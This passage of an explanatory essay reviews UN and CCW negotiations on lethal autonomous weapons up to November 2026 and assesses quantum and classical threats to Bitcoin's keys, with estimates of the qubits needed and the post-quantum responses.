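In its 2023 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in its 2024 resolution it arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 it went further and called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed the 2025 one. The United Kingdom voted for all three.

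In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states agreed, including 66 parties to the CCW. That was just over half of the parties. By November around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters correspondent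 Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The parties decided that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. They left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

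*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Farge also attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition.

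The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2021 mandate. The group must again "elaborate" proposals, but these must now form "an instrument" rather than just "possible measures". Julien Thoeni, the conference's Swiss president, called the new mandate a significant achievement. Guterres's target was a treaty by the end of 2026, but by then states had not agreed to start negotiating one.

Lee's account of the opposition fits Russia and the United States, but it fits the United Kingdom less well. The UK did not press for a treaty in September 2026, but it welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate to build on it. Opposition from a few powerful states explains only part of the deadlock, because the same states lost the vote in the General Assembly.

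### What the states disagree about

The ban that campaigners often call for would not cover every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch would ban those that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and would regulate the rest. Its proposal would outlaw an autonomous drone that hunts soldiers, even if the drone never hit a civilian. Its strongest argument is that selecting people as targets from sensor data violates their dignity by treating them as objects to be sorted, however accurate the machine is.

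France, Spain and New Zealand also favour two tiers. New Zealand wants the result to be binding, while France told the preparatory meeting that it would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Two tiers would let states keep useful defensive weapons while giving up the most dangerous ones, but a ban limited to weapons that are already illegal may change very little. Austria answers that a common text would still help, because without one each government will interpret the law in its own way.

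Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argues that humanitarian law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians, a benefit Lee also acknowledges. The United States would rather clarify how existing law applies and have states share their practices voluntarily. India worries that new rules could stigmatise technology with peaceful uses. The strongest argument against new rules is that an indiscriminate attack is a crime whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But the law holds people responsible for what they intended or could foresee, which is hard to do if nobody can predict what a weapon will attack. The references to predictability that were dropped from the expert group's text would have addressed this problem.

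### Official policy on human control

The US directive on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

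Lee's prediction was partly out of date when he made it, since the United States had declined to require a human in the loop nine years earlier. Russia takes a similar position, and told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. According to Italy, even the wording that all the parties accepted in September 2026 lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Much as Lee expected, the major military powers reject a definition of human control strict enough to slow their weapons down, though none openly rejects human control itself.

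Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase would rule out an autonomous weapon, because a commander who launches one is involved in the decision. An agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024 was narrower but clearer. The White House's written account said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

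### Lasers, gas and mines

Lee took hope from earlier bans, and the most encouraging precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. The CCW's parties adopted it by consensus in 1995, before these weapons were standard equipment in any army. The United States had resisted the ban until shortly before then, so a powerful opponent can change its position. But the ban was also easy to accept because it took away little that armies needed. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and still allows range-finders and targeting lasers. Autonomy is much more useful to armies, partly because it can help drones get through the jamming that defeats so many of them in Ukraine.

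Chemical weapons are a harder case, because armies had used them on a huge scale. The 1993 convention banning them created an inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But international investigators found that Syrian government forces used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined. Lee's optimism is least justified for biological weapons, which are also on his list. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing the 1972 ban, which has no inspectorate.

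Inspectors can look for the particular chemicals that nerve agents require and the traces they leave, but a drone's software determines whether a pilot chooses its targets or the drone does. An inspector could find nothing wrong with the drone, and its owner could change the software the next day.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officers want governments to consider this. Campaigners and willing governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and even some that stayed out stopped using or exporting mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never signed the ban.

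## Quantum computers and the keys that protect Bitcoin

In the story, the killer pays for the drones by robbing early bitcoin wallets with a quantum computer. No publicly known machine could do that in December 2026, but estimates of the size of machine needed have fallen considerably since Lee wrote. At the start of December, governments also warned of a threat to today's cryptography that may not involve quantum computers.

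### From a public key to stolen coins

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, lists coins that people have received but not yet spent. To spend a coin, its owner signs a transaction with a secret number called a private key. The network then checks the signature against the matching public key.

Bitcoin's keys come from an elliptic curve called secp256k1, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. The private key is a number k of up to 256 bits. The public key is the point Q = kG, which a wallet finds by adding together k copies of a fixed, published point G. Shortcuts make this calculation easy, but the best published attack for an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^128 steps to get from Q back to k.

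In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that recovers k quickly. A quantum computer evaluates f(a, b) = aG + bQ over a superposition of a vast number of pairs (a, b). Because Q = kG, adding k to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged, so the function repeats in a pattern that depends on k. The quantum Fourier transform then cancels outcomes that don't fit the pattern. A measurement gives a clue to the pattern, which an ordinary computer uses to work out k.

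The thief can now sign a transaction that sends the coins to a new address, and the network will accept it because the signature is as valid as the owner's. The thief forges a signature without decrypting anything, so the usual description of the story's theft as breaking encryption is imprecise. IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint* (2026) makes the same distinction. Anyone can download the blockchain, so the thief wouldn't have to break into a data centre to find the public keys.

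### Which coins show their keys

The attack needs a public key, and the public keys for the oldest coins are visible. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) count a little over 1.7 million bitcoins, nearly 9 percent of the total, in an early format that records the public key in full. These include rewards that miners earned in 2009 and 2010, when Satoshi Nakamoto was active, many of them in lots of 50 bitcoins. The count appears in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper from Google and its collaborators that PRX Quantum later published.

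Many later addresses show only a hash of the public key, a digital fingerprint that Shor's algorithm cannot reverse. The key becomes visible when the owner spends from the address, so anyone who keeps using that address loses the protection. Taproot, an address format introduced in 2021, exposes the key again. Altogether, Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoins with exposed keys.

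A thief can work on an exposed key for weeks. With a hashed address, the thief has to find the private key between the owner announcing a payment and the network recording it, about ten minutes on average. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer would succeed just under 41 percent of the time on an uncongested network. Robbing old wallets, as in the story, is much easier. At $6,000 per bitcoin, which the market price has exceeded for years, one lot of 50 bitcoins would pay for 300 drones at Lee's price.

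### How large a machine?

The machine Lee describes had 4,000 logical qubits and over a million physical ones, which was too few physical qubits by the standards of 2021. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) had estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common form of public-key cryptography, would take 20 million. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate that breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve within an hour would take 317 million.

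His count of logical qubits, however, was too high. A 2017 estimate put the number needed to break Bitcoin's curve at only about 2,330. His figure may be one for RSA, since a circuit from 2003 factors an n-bit number with 2n + 3 qubits, which makes 4,099 for RSA-2048.

Newer designs need far fewer physical qubits. The ratios in the table come from dividing each design's physical qubits by its logical ones.

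| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Physical per logical | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, according to tianpan.co | Old bitcoin wallets | Over 1 million | 250 or more | No figure |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | About 3,200 | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Up to about 710 | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Bitcoin's curve | Under 500,000 | Up to about 420 | 18 to 23 minutes |
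| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | Bitcoin's curve | 19,397 | 13 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 16 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Bitcoin's curve | About 29,600 | 20 | About an hour |

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) keeps the hardware assumptions of 2019: a flat grid of qubits, each connected to its nearest neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error correction every microsecond. The twentyfold saving therefore comes entirely from better methods. The new algorithm works with remainders after division by many small primes, which take up less space than a full 2,048-bit number, and it packs idle logical qubits more tightly. But the estimate assumes that every qubit on the grid works, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield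 Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

Google's design for attacking Bitcoin's elliptic curve uses similar superconducting hardware and at most 1,200 logical qubits, or 1,450 in a faster version. Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits to prevent misuse, but published a cryptographic proof that they had a circuit of the stated size for the main step and that it passed a test on 9,000 random inputs. Withholding the circuits gained little time, because another researcher, André Schrottenloher, published comparable ones in June 2026.

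IonQ, which builds computers from electrically trapped ions, reached a much lower count of 19,397 ions. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate a 63 percent chance of success per attempt. Their design needs an error rate of about one in 10,000, which IonQ has demonstrated on only two ions. *IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) uses IonQ's formula to calculate that an attempt would almost certainly fail at twice that error rate.

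Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues wrote *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) for the French company Alice & Bob. The company's cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so most of the error correction can deal with the other kind. The paper's low qubit count depends on each qubit going about a hundred years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If that time were only an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits.

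The two small designs need fewer qubits but much better ones, and both come from companies that sell such hardware. Both would also be slower than Google's design at breaking the elliptic curve Bitcoin uses. IonQ's machine would need about 41 days on average to recover a key, allowing for failed attempts, so it could take roughly 450 bitcoins a year from 50-bitcoin wallets. Google's could take 3,000 to 4,000 bitcoins a day, and would still need more than a year to empty all the early wallets. IonQ's machine could steal enough to pay for the story's drones, but only Google's could steal a fortune like Satoshi's before everyone noticed.

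### The machines that exist

*Quantum Horizon* puts the largest machines at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121, though the company has since favoured smaller chips with fewer errors, such as the 120-qubit Nighthawk. Google's Willow has 105. Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer, Helios, has 98, and the company has made 48 logical qubits from them. A team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra has made 96 logical qubits.

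Google's design needs about 12 times as many logical qubits as the Harvard team has made, but the gap in reliability is larger. Helios uses about two physical qubits for each logical one, which allows little error correction. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, breaking RSA-2048 requires billions of logical operations without an error, while a machine without error correction can perform thousands.

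Companies promise to close the gap quickly. In 2025 IBM announced Starling, a machine due in 2029 that would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, too few to attack Bitcoin. Its successor, Blue Jay, due in 2033, would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, enough for Google's circuit. Quantinuum also plans a fully error-corrected computer for 2029. IonQ's roadmap is the most ambitious, with 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits in 2028, although its current commercial machines have about 100 physical qubits. IonQ promises an error rate below one in 10 million for those logical qubits, but the memory in its Bitcoin design needs a rate of about one in 100 billion.

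These are sales targets as well as engineering plans. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that progress will stay slow. Babbush and colleagues expect it to come in jumps, as engineers overcome particular obstacles, and warn that little time may pass between breaking a toy 32-bit elliptic curve and breaking the one Bitcoin uses.

### Lee's 80 percent

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks experts when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, reports that experts in the latest survey put the average chance of this happening in the next ten years at between 28 and 49 percent, the highest estimate so far. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells post-quantum protection, but the figures come from the institute.

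The ten-year forecast extends only to about 2035. If the chance stayed the same each year, the range would rise to about 39 to 64 percent over 15 years, still below Lee's reported 80 percent. But the annual chance should rise as machines improve, and the experts answered before IonQ and Alice & Bob published their designs. The survey's task is also harder than Lee's, because a thief robbing an old wallet can wait weeks. His figure looks high but defensible, unlike his claim about a $10 million swarm.

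### Changing the locks

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm cannot solve. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three main post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Slides by Stern (2026) list both among the methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) approves for national security systems.

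In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the most important federal systems must adopt post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 for the rest. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. On these schedules, the most sensitive systems would be ready long before 2041.

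Bitcoin is harder to change, since nobody can order its users to upgrade. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, and earlier proposals to put more data through the network have split its users. A draft proposal called BIP-360 would again hide the keys behind Taproot-style addresses, but payments would still reveal them. Above all, an upgrade cannot protect coins whose owners have died, lost their keys or failed to act. Babbush and colleagues think 2.3 million such bitcoins may have exposed keys.

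Users are therefore debating whether to freeze them. The developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed in 2025 that the network reject old-style signatures after giving owners several years to move their coins. Opponents can reply that this breaks Bitcoin's central promise, that only the holder of a key controls the coins. But if users do nothing, the coins will go to whoever first builds the machine. A compromise called Hourglass would limit how quickly anyone could spend the oldest coins, so that a thief could not sell them all at once. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments could also license "digital salvage", treating abandoned coins like sunken treasure.

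A freeze would make the theft in the story impossible, however powerful the quantum computer. Lee's forecast therefore depends on whether Bitcoin's users adopt one, as well as on whether engineers can build the computer.

### Two warnings in one week

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published papers on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company's unreleased models had found a new quantum attack. The attack does not break any scheme in use. It outperforms existing methods only on versions of the schemes far larger than the real ones, and running it would take a quantum computer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a review for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the attack does not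 break lattice cryptography. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. That is a reason to choose Bitcoin's next signatures carefully, but it does not endanger the present ones.

The second warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems or describe the discoveries. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

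Some early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the advisory with Anthropic's papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that they were separate. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, that it affected other algorithms now in use, and that there was "no immediate threat". He would not say whether it involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

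Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that someone has found an attack for ordinary computers, and that common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he argues that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentions no such advance. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

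The NSA's guidance gives this theory some support. The agency tells operators to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It does not say that anyone has broken the methods on its removal list, and it had not approved them for these systems anyway. Its older rules already required larger curves and 3,072-bit RSA, so it might have issued much the same list without any discovery. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Valsorda's inference is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and the curves he names do not include Bitcoin's.

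If he is right and the attack also works on Bitcoin's curve, a thief with the method and enough ordinary computing power could carry out the story's theft without a quantum computer, perhaps many years before 2041. Lee would then have been right that the old keys were vulnerable but wrong about what would break them. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, which would also rule out a lone physicist. The defences would be much the same as those against a quantum computer, since hashes would still hide unused keys and post-quantum signatures do not rely on elliptic curves.

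Hours after the American warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address. Nobody can tell from the blockchain who moved them, because a forged signature would look exactly like a real one, but it was most likely their worried owners. If so, some of the coins that a freeze might affect still have living owners.

### A theft that needed no quantum computer

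In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). A November Futurism report says Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new step, since the others needed no AI. At Lee's price of $1,000 per drone, the stolen money would buy more than six million drones.
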